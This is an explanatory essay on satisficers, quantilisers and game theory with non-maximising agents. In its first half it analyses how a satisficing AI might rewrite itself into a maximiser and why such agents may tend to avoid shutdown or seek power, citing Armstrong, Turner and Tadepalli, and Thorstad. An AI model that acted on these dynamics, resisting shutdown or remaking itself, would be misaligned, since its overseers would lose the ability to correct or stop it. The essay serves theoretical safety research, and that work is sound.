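An agent that wants to save effort could also get something else to do the work. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that this makes satisficers dangerous. He considers an agent with a target of nine expected paperclips, which is satisfied once it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten. It doesn't turn the universe into paperclips or obsessively count the ones it has.

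Now suppose this agent can rewrite its own program. It has some strategy that would reach the target. A maximiser with the same payoff function could follow the same strategy, or a better one if it found one. In general, then,

expected payoff if a maximiser is in charge ≥ expected payoff if a satisficer is in charge.

If the satisficer's strategy reaches 9, so does rewriting itself as a maximiser and leaving the rest to that maximiser. If the strategy is complicated and the rewrite is simple, the rewrite is the easier way to reach the target. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless someone has found a very reliable way to forbid such rewrites.

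The inequality shows that becoming a maximiser is *acceptable* to the satisficer. It doesn't show that the satisficer would choose it, although the title says satisficers "want" to. To show that, Armstrong also has to claim that the rewrite is easy and assume a search that finds easy options first. Arbital draws the same distinction by calling satisficing reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, since a satisficer can approve of building either another satisficer or a maximiser.

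Anchored satisficers have the same weakness, because the best option is always at least as good as the anchor. Arbital also discusses the "meliorizer", which replaces its current policy only with one of higher expected payoff. It resembles an anchored satisficer whose anchor moves up with each improvement, and becoming a maximiser may count as an improvement for it too.

In one case a satisficer has to change. A reader of Armstrong's post invented Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips who enters a game show. The host tosses a coin. If Sally loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she may take 9, or turn them down and get 10. Sally knows that she would take the 9, since they meet her target. Her expected payoff before the toss is therefore

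½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5,

which is too low. A maximiser would hold out for the 10, giving ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. Rewriting herself as a maximiser meets the target and staying as she is doesn't. Even if she would choose at random between the 9 and the 10, she would expect only 8.75.

But Sally only needs to commit in advance to turning down the 9, not to become a maximiser in general. A satisficer that chooses a whole plan at the start and sticks to it can do this without rewriting itself. It acts like a maximiser here because only the best plan reaches the target. If the target were 8.5, either plan would reach it. Armstrong suggested that a satisficer with limited computing power might still rewrite itself as a precaution, if it couldn't work out all the right plans beforehand.

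### Search costs and definitions

Armstrong mentions only in passing that his inequality may not hold if other agents penalise an agent for being a maximiser. This exception could matter a lot in practice. If people would switch off any machine that started to acquire resources without limit, a satisficer with modest demands might be more likely to reach its target than a maximiser. The inequality also assumes that the new maximiser has exactly the same payoff function and is competent to pursue it. An agent that isn't sure it can build such a successor has a reason to do the job itself, although a low target leaves more room for mistakes.

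Some readers objected that a satisficer avoids the effort of maximising, so it would have no reason to resume it. An agent whose payoff subtracts the effort of thinking, like the maximiser in Simon's appendix, has no reason to become a maximiser that ignores this effort. But *Mild optimization* points out that if only its own effort counts, a clever and lazy agent may build a powerful optimiser because doing so takes it little work. The effort subtracted would have to include everything that its successors do.

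Another objection is that Armstrong should have included the agent's satisfaction in its payoff function. An agent whose payoff stops at 9 gains nothing from a tenth paperclip, so it is indifferent between staying as it is and becoming a paperclip maximiser, at least when the outcomes are certain. With a capped payoff, Sally would expect 8.5 whatever she did and would have no reason to rewrite herself. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximiser with a bounded payoff. He thought the two sides agreed about how each agent would behave and now disagreed only about which to call a "satisficer".

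That seems mostly right, but the choice of definition affects which danger a designer has to worry about. The threshold satisficer may accept a long shot at 100 billion paperclips or a maximising successor. The capped maximiser rejects the long shot but may take extreme measures to gain a little more certainty.

Another reply is that most agents care about more than one thing. Maximising one could ruin the others, so a satisficer with several targets might reject a maximising successor. Armstrong answered that several targets can always be merged into one. The merged payoff is the smallest of the amounts by which the outcome exceeds each target. The merger isn't exact when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two goals exceeds its target by 10, while the other falls short by 5. Each goal exceeds its target by 2.5 on average, so an agent with separate targets accepts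 the gamble. The merged payoff is −5 either way, so the merged agent refuses. Armstrong's conclusion still holds, because a maximiser of the merged payoff would be an acceptable successor whenever it could expect to meet all the targets. But that successor would have to look after every goal on the list. If the list covers much of what people care about, it should be less dangerous than a paperclip maximiser.

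### Undefined behaviour and an upper limit

By 2015 Armstrong argued that the main problem with a satisficer was its undefined behaviour, and no longer its move to maximising. We imagine that it will do the minimum required to reach its goal, but nobody has specified what "minimum" means. Suppose an agent needs an expected payoff of 0.5 and can get a payoff of 1 by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. It could meet the target by pressing the button and doing nothing else, by writing a giant novel first, or by turning itself into a maximiser of almost any payoff function that still has the button pressed. Becoming a paperclip maximiser is one of a great many acceptable options, most of which nobody intended.

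This criticism seems stronger than the one from 2011, because it needs no assumption about what is easy. It also applies to agents that can't rewrite themselves. At many steps in its reasoning, an agent can take either the highest-ranked candidate or a random good one, and the satisficer's rule allows both.

Adding a requirement to stay satisfied doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong considered an agent that must never let its expected payoff fall below the target. Once it had reached the target, it could blind itself or switch itself off, because it would then learn nothing that could lower its expected payoff.

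Armstrong (2017), in *Agents that don't become maximisers*, considers a doubly bounded satisficer, which accepts only policies whose expected payoff lies between a lower and an upper bound. An ordinary satisficer accepts any policy that reaches its threshold, so if it accepts any policy, it also accepts the maximiser's choice, which has the highest expected payoff. A doubly bounded satisficer may reject that choice because its expected payoff may exceed the upper bound.

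The resulting agent may have to make choices that fit no consistent ranking of its actions. Suppose three actions have payoffs of 0, 5 and 10, and the agent needs an expected payoff between 4 and 6. Someone will remove one action at random, and the agent must decide in advance what to choose from each remaining pair. It could choose 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0. The average is (0 + 5 + 10)/3 = 5, which is in the range, but these choices form a cycle, so no payoff function ranks the actions this way. The reverse cycle also averages 5. The other six ways of choosing one action from each pair all fit a consistent ranking, but their averages fall outside the range.

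The agent doesn't have to choose like this if it waits to see which action is gone. It can then take 5 if 5 is available and otherwise toss a coin between 0 and 10. But it may have reasons to avoid information. For example, an agent whose target requires it to stay unsure about something is better off not watching a video that would settle the matter.

The upper bound also doesn't keep the agent away from extreme plans. If an extreme plan has an expected payoff of 10 and doing nothing has a payoff of 0, the agent can toss a coin between them, which averages 5 but means carrying out the extreme plan half the time. The bound limits only the average payoff, and the danger depends on which plans the agent might carry out. A quantiliser gives some protection here because its cap applies to each option separately. Still, the doubly bounded satisficer shows that an agent can be something other than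 a maximiser without having any general reason to become one.

### Why satisficers may avoid shutdown too

A satisficer could be dangerous without building anything, if most of its acceptable options involve staying in operation or gaining resources. Alexander Turner and others proved that, for most payoff functions, maximisers do best by keeping their options open. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended this result to a much wider class of choice rules, including satisficing.

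The key idea is retargetability. Let A be a small set of options, such as shutdown, and let B be a larger set, such as the options in which the agent keeps running. A payoff function favours A if it makes the agent more likely to choose from A than from B, and favours B if the reverse holds. We can rearrange a payoff function by swapping the payoffs of different outcomes. The agent's decision rule is n-fold retargetable if every payoff function that favours A has n rearrangements that favour B, and no two payoff functions share any of these n rearrangements. The theorem is that, among all the rearrangements of any payoff function, those that favour B then outnumber those that favour A by at least n to 1, because each one that favours A has its own n that favour B.

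Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the video game *Pac-Man*. The player can die at once by meeting a ghost, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign payoffs of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death is best in two of them, so a maximiser survives in the other four. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 accepts the outcomes worth 10 and 5 and picks between them at random. It always survives in the two cases where death is worth 0. In the other four, it accepts death and one fruit, so it survives half the time. The satisficer is never more likely to die than to survive, and its average chance of survival is (2 × 1 + 4 × ½)/6 = 2/3, the same as the maximiser's.

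This works because neither agent's choice depends on the names of the outcomes. If the ghost and the apple swap payoffs, they also swap probabilities. The same is true of any rule that depends only on expected payoffs, including rules that pick the *worst* option or the best of a few random draws. An agent that always moves down, whatever the payoffs, is not retargetable.

Having more options isn't enough, though. B has to contain copies of A, meaning options that would look like A if we relabelled the outcomes. Suppose A is certain shutdown, and B contains two gambles over two other outcomes, one with chances of 30 and 70 per cent and the other with those chances reversed. If the three outcomes have payoffs of 10, 9 and 0 in some order, shutdown is best whenever its payoff is 10 or 9, so A is favoured in four of the six possible orders even though B has more options.

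The table compares the three kinds of agent when one option is shutdown and three others keep the agent running. It averages over all 24 ways to assign the payoffs 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these options. In the rows with a "cautious base", γ gives shutdown a probability of 0.9 and each of the other options 1/30.

| Agent | Average probability that it keeps running |
|---|---|
| Maximiser | 0.75 |
| Satisficer with α = 3, picking uniformly | 0.75 |
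| 0.5-quantiliser, uniform base | 0.75 |
| Satisficer anchored on shutdown, picking uniformly | 0.48 |
| Satisficer with α = 3, searching by draws from the cautious base | 0.52 |
| 0.5-quantiliser, cautious base | 0.10 |
| 0.1-quantiliser, cautious base | 0.50 |
| 0.01-quantiliser, cautious base | 0.75 |

The top three agents in the table treat all four options alike, so on average each option gets a quarter of the probability. Neither satisficing nor quantilising from a uniform base changes this. Turner and Tadepalli's result for quantilisers assumes a uniform base distribution, and the table shows that the outcome depends heavily on that assumption. With the cautious base, each option other than shutdown has only 1/30 of the probability. Even if all three rank above shutdown, they fill 0.1 of a slice of 0.5, so the agent keeps running with probability 0.2. If shutdown ranks first, it fills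 the whole slice and the agent never keeps running. Averaged over shutdown's four possible ranks, the probability that the agent keeps running is 0.1.

The protection therefore comes from the base distribution, and a small q removes it. At q = 0.01, any one of the other options can fill the slice, so the agent shuts down only when shutdown ranks first. The satisficer that searches by drawing from the same base gets less protection than the 0.5-quantiliser, because when shutdown falls below its threshold, the satisficer keeps drawing until it finds another option.

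A base that mostly shuts down also has a practical drawback. An agent that switches itself off nine times in ten isn't much use, and its operators would probably restart it until it did something interesting. γ would then need to be safe *among the plans that do something interesting*, which a high overall probability of shutdown doesn't guarantee.

### What the counting leaves out

These averages give every assignment of payoffs equal weight. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this is one of several reasons why such theorems tell us little about catastrophe. He criticises the earlier theorem about maximisers, but expects much of his criticism to apply to later versions. He separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't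 rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that many kinds of intelligent agent would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

Thorstad first objects that avoiding shutdown is different from trying to disempower people. It would help explain why people couldn't stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but it doesn't show that an agent would try. One possible reply is that keeping options open requires taking resources from people. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could also close off options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with. And "power" in the earlier theorem means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, which is just as useful to an agent that wants to benefit humanity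 or save the whales.

He also describes a trick that would defeat the theorem. The single shutdown state is replaced with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it might count sheep. If twelve sheep-counting states replace shutdown in the example with four options, there are fifteen options, and an agent of any of the three kinds that treats them alike keeps running outside Dreamland with probability 3/15, or 0.2. This would be an easy way to make real agents safe if the theorem describes them. But if a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict what it will do, in the original argument as well.

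This is a good objection to reading the 3/4 in the table as a forecast. It shows that the theorem's result depends on how we divide the world into outcomes, not that the theorem is false. A defender would have to explain why some divisions are more natural than others. For example, a running agent may be able to bring about outcomes that differ in ways that matter to people's goals, while the number of sheep does not matter to them.

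Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the payoffs it has, not on rearranged versions of them. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could swap the two numbers, but that doesn't show he might easily have had the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour a crime, but it hardly makes him more likely to commit one. Likewise, a system with a decent capacity for moral learning and reasonable training data doesn't need luck to end up with harmless goals.

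The force of this argument depends on how the agent gets its payoffs. Turner and Tadepalli discuss training using *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game that is hard for machines to learn. A weak learning algorithm never gets out of the first room, so no change of reward can make it leave. If an algorithm that can explore three more rooms stays in the first room for a key, the key's reward must be larger than that of the sword further on. Swapping the two rewards makes it leave for the sword. They expect better algorithms to be more retargetable in general, because much of an algorithm's usefulness comes from being able to train a system for many different tasks.

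That supports the claim that changes in reward *can* redirect a capable system, but it doesn't show which rewards people will choose or which goals will result. Turner and Tadepalli point out that their results are no cause for concern if the agent's goals match human interests, and that the results don't prove anyone will build a system that seeks power over the world. Their theorem seems most useful as a warning to designers who know very little about the goals their training produces, since designers who know more have less reason to weight all rearrangements equally.

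Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a similar middle position. He finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but thinks it may have limited use for prediction, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. The idea is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

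Knowledge of the goals can also reveal a difference between satisficers and maximisers that cancels out in the averages. Suppose the designers can guarantee shutdown a payoff of 3, but another option has a payoff of 4. The maximiser never shuts down. The satisficer with α = 3 shuts down half the time if it picks uniformly, and every time if its designers add a tie-break in favour of shutdown. In the full average, the uniform satisficer loses this advantage because it also shuts down only half the time when shutdown is the best option. Designers may find it much easier to make shutdown good enough than to make it best, but they still have to supply the tie-break.

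## Combining different rules in one shared outcome

When several agents share one outcome, the value of an option to one agent depends on what the others choose, and the agents may follow different choice rules. Traditional game theory assumes that they are all maximisers, while higher-order game theory lets each agent have any choice rule. The name comes from higher-order functions, which take other functions as inputs. A choice rule is a higher-order function because its input is a payoff function.

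The approach grew out of proof theory, a branch of mathematical logic. *Higher-Order Game Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) presented it to economists. The second part of *Game Theory without Argmax* (Cleo Nardo, 2023) brought it to LessWrong and applied it to the milder agents that interest AI safety researchers. Nardo opens by asking whether a satisficer would cooperate with a quantiliser in the prisoner's dilemma. The answer depends on the satisficer's aspiration level and the quantiliser's base distribution.

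### One payoff function for each agent

Take any profile x = (x₁, …, xₙ), where xᵢ is agent i's option. To test whether it is an equilibrium, look at one agent at a time. Hold the others' options fixed, let agent i try each of its own options y, and write down what it would get:

uᵢ(y) = agent i's payoff if it chooses y and the others stay at x.

Agent i now faces an ordinary payoff function, and its choice rule ψᵢ returns the options it accepts. The profile is an equilibrium if

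xᵢ ∈ ψᵢ(uᵢ) for every agent i.

If every ψᵢ is argmax, this is Nash's definition. If there is only one agent, the equilibria are the options it accepts. When each agent accepts anything within ε of its best payoff, the result is an epsilon-equilibrium. When each accepts any of its k best options, the result is what Pradelski and Tarbush (2024) call a satisficing equilibrium.

The definition doesn't depend on what the agents believe. Nardo notes that an economist might explain an equilibrium by the agents' knowledge of the game and of each other, a biologist by natural selection, and an engineer by the training of a neural network. Capucci (2023), in *Diegetic Representation of Feedback in Open Games*, makes the comparison with alternative choices part of the game's own dynamics and finds that the result closely resembles how programs learn by repeated small corrections. But the definition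 itself only tests whether a profile is an equilibrium, and doesn't explain how the agents would reach it.

The approach is attractive partly because it lets us change the situation without changing the agents. Hedges and colleagues give the example of a couple who each choose between a ballet and a football match. Both care most about being together, but she prefers the ballet and he prefers the football. Each accepts any option that achieves both aims or, if none does, any option that brings them together. There are two equilibria, one where both go to the ballet and one where both go to the football.

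Now suppose the couple agree that if he goes to the football and she isn't there, he will join her at the ballet. This changes how their choices lead to outcomes, but not their choice rules. If he sets out for the football, she can now have both his company and the ballet by going to the ballet, so she no longer accepts the football. Both going to the football is therefore no longer an equilibrium, and they end up at the ballet wherever he goes first.

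### Three agents order one drink

In Nardo's main example, a maximiser, a satisficer and a quantiliser each order from a separate menu at a bar, and the barman mixes their orders into a single cocktail. Nardo doesn't specify the menus or tastes, but if we assign numbers to them, we can find every equilibrium.

Suppose a maximiser, a satisficer and a quantiliser share a drink. Each orders 0, 1, 2 or 3 measures of spirit for it, and its strength is the total, T. The maximiser wants T as close as possible to 5. The satisficer accepts any T from 1 to 5, for example because its payoff is −|T − 3| and α = −2. The quantiliser's payoff is T. It is set-valued, with a uniform base distribution and q = ½, so it accepts the top half of its menu. Ordering more makes the drink stronger whatever the others order, so the top half is always {2, 3}.

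Write each profile in the order maximiser, satisficer, quantiliser. At (1, 1, 2) the total is 4. The satisficer and the quantiliser both accept their orders, but the maximiser could order 2 and bring the total to 5, so this isn't an equilibrium. Exactly seven profiles pass all three tests:

(3, 0, 2), (2, 1, 2), (1, 2, 2), (0, 3, 2), (2, 0, 3), (1, 1, 3) and (0, 2, 3).

All of them have T = 5. The other two agents always order at least two measures between them, so the maximiser can reach 5 unless they order six. If they do order six, T is at least 6 and the satisficer objects.

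Now suppose a second satisficer replaces the maximiser. It has the same payoff, −|T − 5|, but accepts any payoff of at least −2, so it accepts any T from 3 to 7. Fifteen profiles remain, three with T = 3, five with T = 4 and seven with T = 5. The table adds the agents' requirements one at a time.

| Whose rules apply | Profiles left | Possible T |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 64 | 0 to 9 |
| Quantiliser | 32 | 2 to 8 or 9 depending on the orders |
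| Quantiliser and first satisficer | 16 | 2 to 5 |
| Quantiliser and both satisficers | 15 | 3 to 5 |
| Quantiliser, first satisficer and maximiser | 7 | 5 |

The quantiliser's rule alone allows a total of up to 8 if the quantiliser orders two measures and up to 9 if it orders three. Adding the first satisficer's rule leaves sixteen profiles, and the second satisficer's rule removes only the weakest drink. The maximiser uses all the slack the others leave and gets exactly the drink it wants, which is at the limit of what the first satisficer will accept.

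The first satisficer's favourite strength is 3, but becoming a maximiser that always brought T as close as possible to 3 wouldn't help it. The only equilibria left would be (3, 0, 2) and (2, 0, 3), and both have T = 5. The first satisficer orders nothing in either case, so it can't lower T any further. A stricter standard wouldn't help either. If it accepted only totals up to 4, there would be no equilibrium.

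These counts aren't probabilities, because the rules don't make the profiles equally likely. The agents also can't safely take their orders from different equilibria. If the maximiser orders 3, as in (3, 0, 2), while the others order 2 and 3, as in (0, 2, 3), the total is 8 and the satisficer rejects the drink, even though each agent's order is part of some equilibrium.

### The prisoner's dilemma

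In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent therefore gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other agent does.

In the table, the first letter of each profile is the first agent's option.

| First agent | Second agent | Equilibria |
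|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | Maximiser | DD |
| Threshold satisficer, α = 2 | Threshold satisficer, α = 2 | CC |
| Threshold satisficer, α = 1 | Threshold satisficer, α = 1 | CC, DD |
| Threshold satisficer, α = 1 | Maximiser | DD |
| Threshold satisficer, α = 2 | Maximiser | none |
| ½-quantiliser, uniform base | Maximiser | DD |
| Threshold satisficer, α = 2 | ½-quantiliser, uniform base | none |
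| Satisficer anchored on C | Satisficer anchored on C | CC, CD, DC, DD |

Two satisficers with α = 2 can only cooperate, because CC is the only profile that gives both of them at least 2. With α = 1, mutual defection is also good enough. The ½-quantiliser with a uniform base has two options, so its top half contains only the better one, and it always defects, as a maximiser does.

An α = 2 satisficer has no acceptable reply to a defector, since cooperating gives it 0 and defecting gives it 1. In the first part of *Game Theory without Argmax* (2023), Nardo suggests that a choice rule that returns nothing can mean either that the model of the agent is wrong, because any observed choice would contradict it, or that the agent's program crashes or never finishes. A real satisficer would presumably still act. If it lowers its aspiration level when satisfactory options are hard to find, as Simon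 proposed, then α eventually falls to 1 and the pair settles on DD.

Whether a satisficer and a quantiliser can cooperate in equilibrium depends on the quantiliser's base distribution. With α = 2 and a uniform base, the pair has no equilibrium. If the base distribution instead describes people who defect only one time in ten, its top half contains all of D and part of C, so the set-valued quantiliser accepts both. The pair then has two equilibria. In one, both cooperate (CC), and in the other, the satisficer defects while the quantiliser cooperates.

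### Milder rules and bad equilibria

Nardo calls one choice rule more selective than another if it never accepts an option that the other rejects. If an agent in a group switches to a less selective rule, every existing equilibrium remains an equilibrium, because the agent still accepts the option it had before. New equilibria may also appear.

An anchored satisficer always accepts the best option, so replacing maximisers with anchored satisficers never removes a bad equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, two satisficers anchored on C accept both C and D, because D always has a higher payoff than C. Mutual cooperation becomes possible, but mutual defection remains possible.

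The threshold satisficer with α = 2 rules out DD because it rejects even the best reply to a defector, which a maximiser would accept. The same strictness can leave the game with no equilibrium.

This result is a reason not to rely on mildness alone when agents share an outcome. To exclude a bad profile, a designer needs at least one agent to reject its own part of that profile. A quantiliser's protection comes mostly from the cap on its probabilities, which the set-valued version leaves out.

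### When is there an equilibrium?

Anchored satisficers always have at least one equilibrium. Let sᵢ be agent i's anchor, and consider the profile (s₁, …, sₙ) in which every agent chooses its anchor. Agent i accepts y whenever

uᵢ(y) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ),

and y = sᵢ plainly satisfies this. The same holds for every agent, so the profile is an equilibrium. The proof works for any payoffs and any number of options, even infinitely many.

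An equilibrium is not guaranteed to be a good outcome. Suppose the two drivers on the narrow road have different anchors, one on the left and the other on the right, so that they collide if both keep to them. Each gets 0, but the collision is still an equilibrium. If the anchors are plans that people approved separately, somebody also needs to check that the plans are safe together.

The guarantee still holds if we add one maximiser with finitely many options to any number of anchored satisficers. The satisficers choose their anchors, which they accept whatever the maximiser does, and the maximiser chooses its best reply.

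The guarantee fails when both players are maximisers. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they don't. In every profile, the loser would have won by showing the other side, so no profile is an equilibrium. If one player is instead a satisficer anchored on heads, there is an equilibrium in which the satisficer shows heads and the maximiser shows whichever side wins.

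Nash's solution was to let players randomise. If both toss their coins fairly, neither can improve its chance of winning. *A generalisation of Nash's theorem with higher-order functionals* (Hedges, 2013) extends Nash's existence theorem for finite games to games with choice rules other than argmax. But no such theorem can cover every rule, because a threshold satisficer whose aspiration level is above every possible payoff has no acceptable option, however it randomises.

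### A group as a single agent

A combination of choice rules is itself a choice rule. It takes the whole table of payoffs and selects the equilibria from the possible profiles. Nardo calls this combination the Nash sum and the agents in it subagents. The order and grouping of the subagents don't affect the result, so in the bar we can first combine the satisficer and the quantiliser into a pair. If the maximiser orders 3, the pair accepts only the orders (0, 2). If the maximiser orders 2, 1 or 0, the pair accepts three, five or seven combinations respectively. Then applying the maximiser's own test leaves the same seven profiles as before.

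A group of maximisers may lack properties that each of its members has, including being a maximiser. In the prisoner's dilemma, two maximisers both defect (DD), although each would prefer that both cooperate (CC). Any overall payoff that rises when both agents' payoffs rise must rank CC above DD, so the pair isn't maximising any such payoff.

The group may also return no option. In matching pennies, each player has a best reply to whichever side the other shows, but the pair has no equilibrium unless the players randomise. Nardo therefore allows choice rules to return the empty set. If the definition required every rule to return something, the combination of two agents might not count as an agent.

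The least obvious failure is that a group may not judge profiles by their outcomes alone. Nardo's example has two children, Angelica and her cousin Tommy, with one cookie each. If Angelica is awake while Tommy sleeps, she takes both cookies. If Tommy is awake while Angelica sleeps, he causes mayhem and both get into trouble. Otherwise they keep one cookie each. With trouble worth −1, the payoffs to Angelica and Tommy are:

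| | Tommy awake | Tommy asleep |
|---|---|---|
| Angelica awake | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Angelica asleep | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

It is an equilibrium for both to be awake, because neither gains by going to sleep, but not for both to be asleep, because Angelica gains by waking up. Each gets one cookie in both cases, though.

Each child alone cares only about payoffs, but the pair treats two equal outcomes differently because the children have different alternatives in each. No scoring of outcomes can reproduce this, since it would have to give the same outcome two different scores. Nardo wonders in a footnote whether this shows something deep about how rules of conduct in groups arise from members who care only about consequences. The example is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, but it does show that we can't infer what a group values just from the outcomes it reaches.

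### Voting for the winner

So far an agent has had to accept the *option* it chose. Hedges and colleagues call a profile that passes this test a selection equilibrium. They also define a weaker concept, the quantifier equilibrium, which only requires the *outcome* to be one that some option acceptable to the agent would have produced.

A version of Keynes's beauty contest shows how the two differ. Three judges each vote for contestant A or B, and the contestant with the most votes wins. Judge 1 wants A to win. Judges 2 and 3 don't mind who wins but want to have voted for the winner.

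Suppose the votes are AAB, so A wins. Judge 3 can't change the result, because A already has two votes. The only vote judge 3 should accept is A. The weaker test still allows AAB, because a vote for A would have led to the same outcome. The stronger test rules it out because judge 3 actually voted for B.

| Votes | Winner | Quantifier equilibrium | Selection equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | A | yes | yes |
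| AAB | A | yes | no |
| ABA | A | yes | no |
| ABB | B | yes | yes |
| BAA | A | yes | yes |
| BAB | B | no | no |
| BBA | B | no | no |
| BBB | B | yes | yes |

The stronger test keeps exactly the profiles in which judges 2 and 3 vote together. The tests differ even more if all three judges want to vote for the winner. All eight profiles then pass the weaker test, but only AAA and BBB pass the stronger one, which is surely the result we want. If all three want to be in the minority, the stronger test keeps the six profiles with one dissenter, while the weaker test again keeps all eight.

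Some of the selection equilibria are still odd. At BAA, judge 1 votes against their preferred contestant, A, because A wins anyway. Ordinary Nash equilibrium has the same weakness, because a voter who can't affect the result has no reason to vote either way.

Hedges and colleagues prove that every selection equilibrium is also a quantifier equilibrium, and that the two coincide when every agent treats options with the same outcome alike. Maximisers and satisficers do this, but a quantiliser might not. When two options tie at the edge of the top slice, Carey's version orders them arbitrarily, so it can accept one and reject the other even if they lead to the same outcome. A profile containing the rejected option could then be a quantifier equilibrium but not a selection equilibrium. Treating tied options alike avoids this problem.

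### Could a payoff function do the same work?

A reader of Nardo's second post asked whether it was trivial that a combination of choice rules is a choice rule. Nardo agreed that the mathematics is trivial, but saw it as a reason to define agents by their choice rules. If we defined an agent by a payoff function or a ranking of outcomes, two agents together would often fail to count as an agent, as the cookie example shows. With the broader definition, results about one agent can carry over to groups. This is a good defence of the definition, but it doesn't show that treating a real group as an agent will tell us much about the group.

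A reader of the first post raised a more serious objection, pointing out that a maximiser with a suitable payoff function can also produce most of this behaviour. The reader was still waiting to hear which AI safety problem needed the more general theory.

A theorem in *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2014) supports much of this objection. It shows how to convert a game with other choice rules into one with maximisers. The new game keeps the same options and gives agent i a payoff of 1 at profile x if i's rule accepts xᵢ there, and 0 if it doesn't. If every rule always accepts at least one option, the Nash equilibria of the new game are exactly the selection equilibria of the old one.

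The proof has two cases. At an equilibrium of the old game, everyone gets 1, the highest possible payoff, so no maximiser has a reason to switch. At any other profile, some agent gets 0 but could get 1 by switching to an option its rule accepts. The switch doesn't change which options the rule accepts, because the payoff function an agent faces depends only on what the others chose.

Threshold satisficers don't meet the theorem's condition, and converting them can change a game's equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, an α = 2 satisficer and a maximiser have no equilibrium. After the conversion, the maximiser gets 1 for defecting, and the satisficer gets 0 whatever it does. Neither can gain by switching from CD or DD, so both are equilibria of the new game.

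A maximiser whose payoff stops rising at 2 comes closer to what we might want. With two such agents, CC is an equilibrium because neither gains by defecting against a cooperator, but DD is also an equilibrium. Against an ordinary maximiser, the capped agent defects and the outcome is DD. A standard payoff function can therefore allow cooperation and avoid the empty result, but this one also allows the mutual defection that two α = 2 satisficers rule out.

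The conversion also loses the sizes of the payoffs, which matter when agents randomise. Suppose the first player in matching pennies gets 3 for matching on heads but only 1 for matching on tails. The second player must show heads a quarter of the time to keep the first indifferent, since ¼ × 3 = ¾ × 1. After the conversion, both kinds of match pay 1, so the second player shows heads half the time.

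The new payoffs may not explain a player's choices. Hedges and colleagues describe a restaurant guest who always orders the second most expensive wine. The guest picks the £20 bottle when the list has bottles at £10, £20 and £30, but picks the £10 bottle if the £30 one runs out. No fixed score for each bottle fits both choices, because the first requires the £20 bottle to score higher than the £10 one and the second requires the reverse. We can still describe the guest as a maximiser by letting each bottle's score depend on the rest of the list, but we need to know the guest's rule before we can work out the scores.

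The same is true of the 0-or-1 payoffs in general. Someone has to calculate them by applying the original rules to the original game, and recalculate them if the game changes. In the bar example, by contrast, we replaced the maximiser with a satisficer and changed nothing else.

Nardo goes further in arguing for separating rules from payoffs. If we know that a robot is a maximiser, but not whether it wants more paperclips or more happy humans, we would usually say that we know its choice rule, argmax, but not its payoff function. Nardo prefers to let the "payoffs" be whole states of the world. We can then learn what each action would lead to by studying the robot's surroundings, and learn its rule by putting it in different surroundings and watching what it chooses. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour.

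This seems a helpful way to think about an agent whose goals are unknown, but it isn't an argument against payoff functions themselves. Nardo also argued that real-valued payoffs take infinitely many bits to write down. The same reader correctly answered that with finitely many options and outcomes, a payoff function that describes the behaviour needs only finitely many bits.

The objection is fairly strong. For rules that always return an option, payoffs of 0 and 1 can reproduce the equilibria, and neither of Nardo's posts contains a safety result that depends on the general theory. The theory is still a convenient way to describe mixed groups and to see what changes when one member changes. Because it allows any choice rule, it gives no predictions until someone specifies the rule, which makes evidence about how agents actually choose more important.

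### Choices as evidence about others

The definition of equilibrium assumes that the other agents' choices stay fixed while one agent considers switching. This fits causal decision theory, which evaluates an option by what it would cause. Evidential decision theory instead evaluates an option by what choosing it would indicate, which matters if two agents are perfect copies, because one agent's cooperation is then strong evidence that the other will cooperate too.

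In an extension that Nardo labels speculative, the evidential agent assumes that if it chooses an option y, its copy also chooses y. In the prisoner's dilemma, it therefore compares mutual cooperation (CC), worth 2, with mutual defection (DD), worth 1. Two evidential maximisers both cooperate, whereas two causal maximisers both defect.

Nardo then combines an evidential satisficer anchored on C with a causal maximiser. They can't influence each other, but they are almost certain to choose the same option. The satisficer accepts an option only if it would get at least 2 when both agents choose that option, so it accepts only C. The maximiser accepts only D. Nardo gives CD as the unique equilibrium.

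A reader noticed that this contradicts the set-up. Nardo had also said to discard profiles in which the agents choose differently, which rules out CD and leaves no profiles.

The reader is right, and the error shows a problem with the extension. The satisficer accepts C because it expects to get 2, but at CD it gets 0. In the ordinary definition, an agent always assigns its current option the payoff it actually gets at that profile. In the evidential version, this is false whenever the agents choose differently.

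Discarding those profiles restores the link, but the result then depends on the anchor. If the satisficer is anchored on D, it needs a payoff of only 1 and accepts both options. The maximiser still defects, which leaves CD and DD. After we discard CD, DD is an equilibrium. If the satisficer is anchored on C, there is no equilibrium, because it accepts only cooperation while the maximiser always defects, so the two can't also be almost certain to choose alike.

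## Stable outcomes among agents who settle for less than the best

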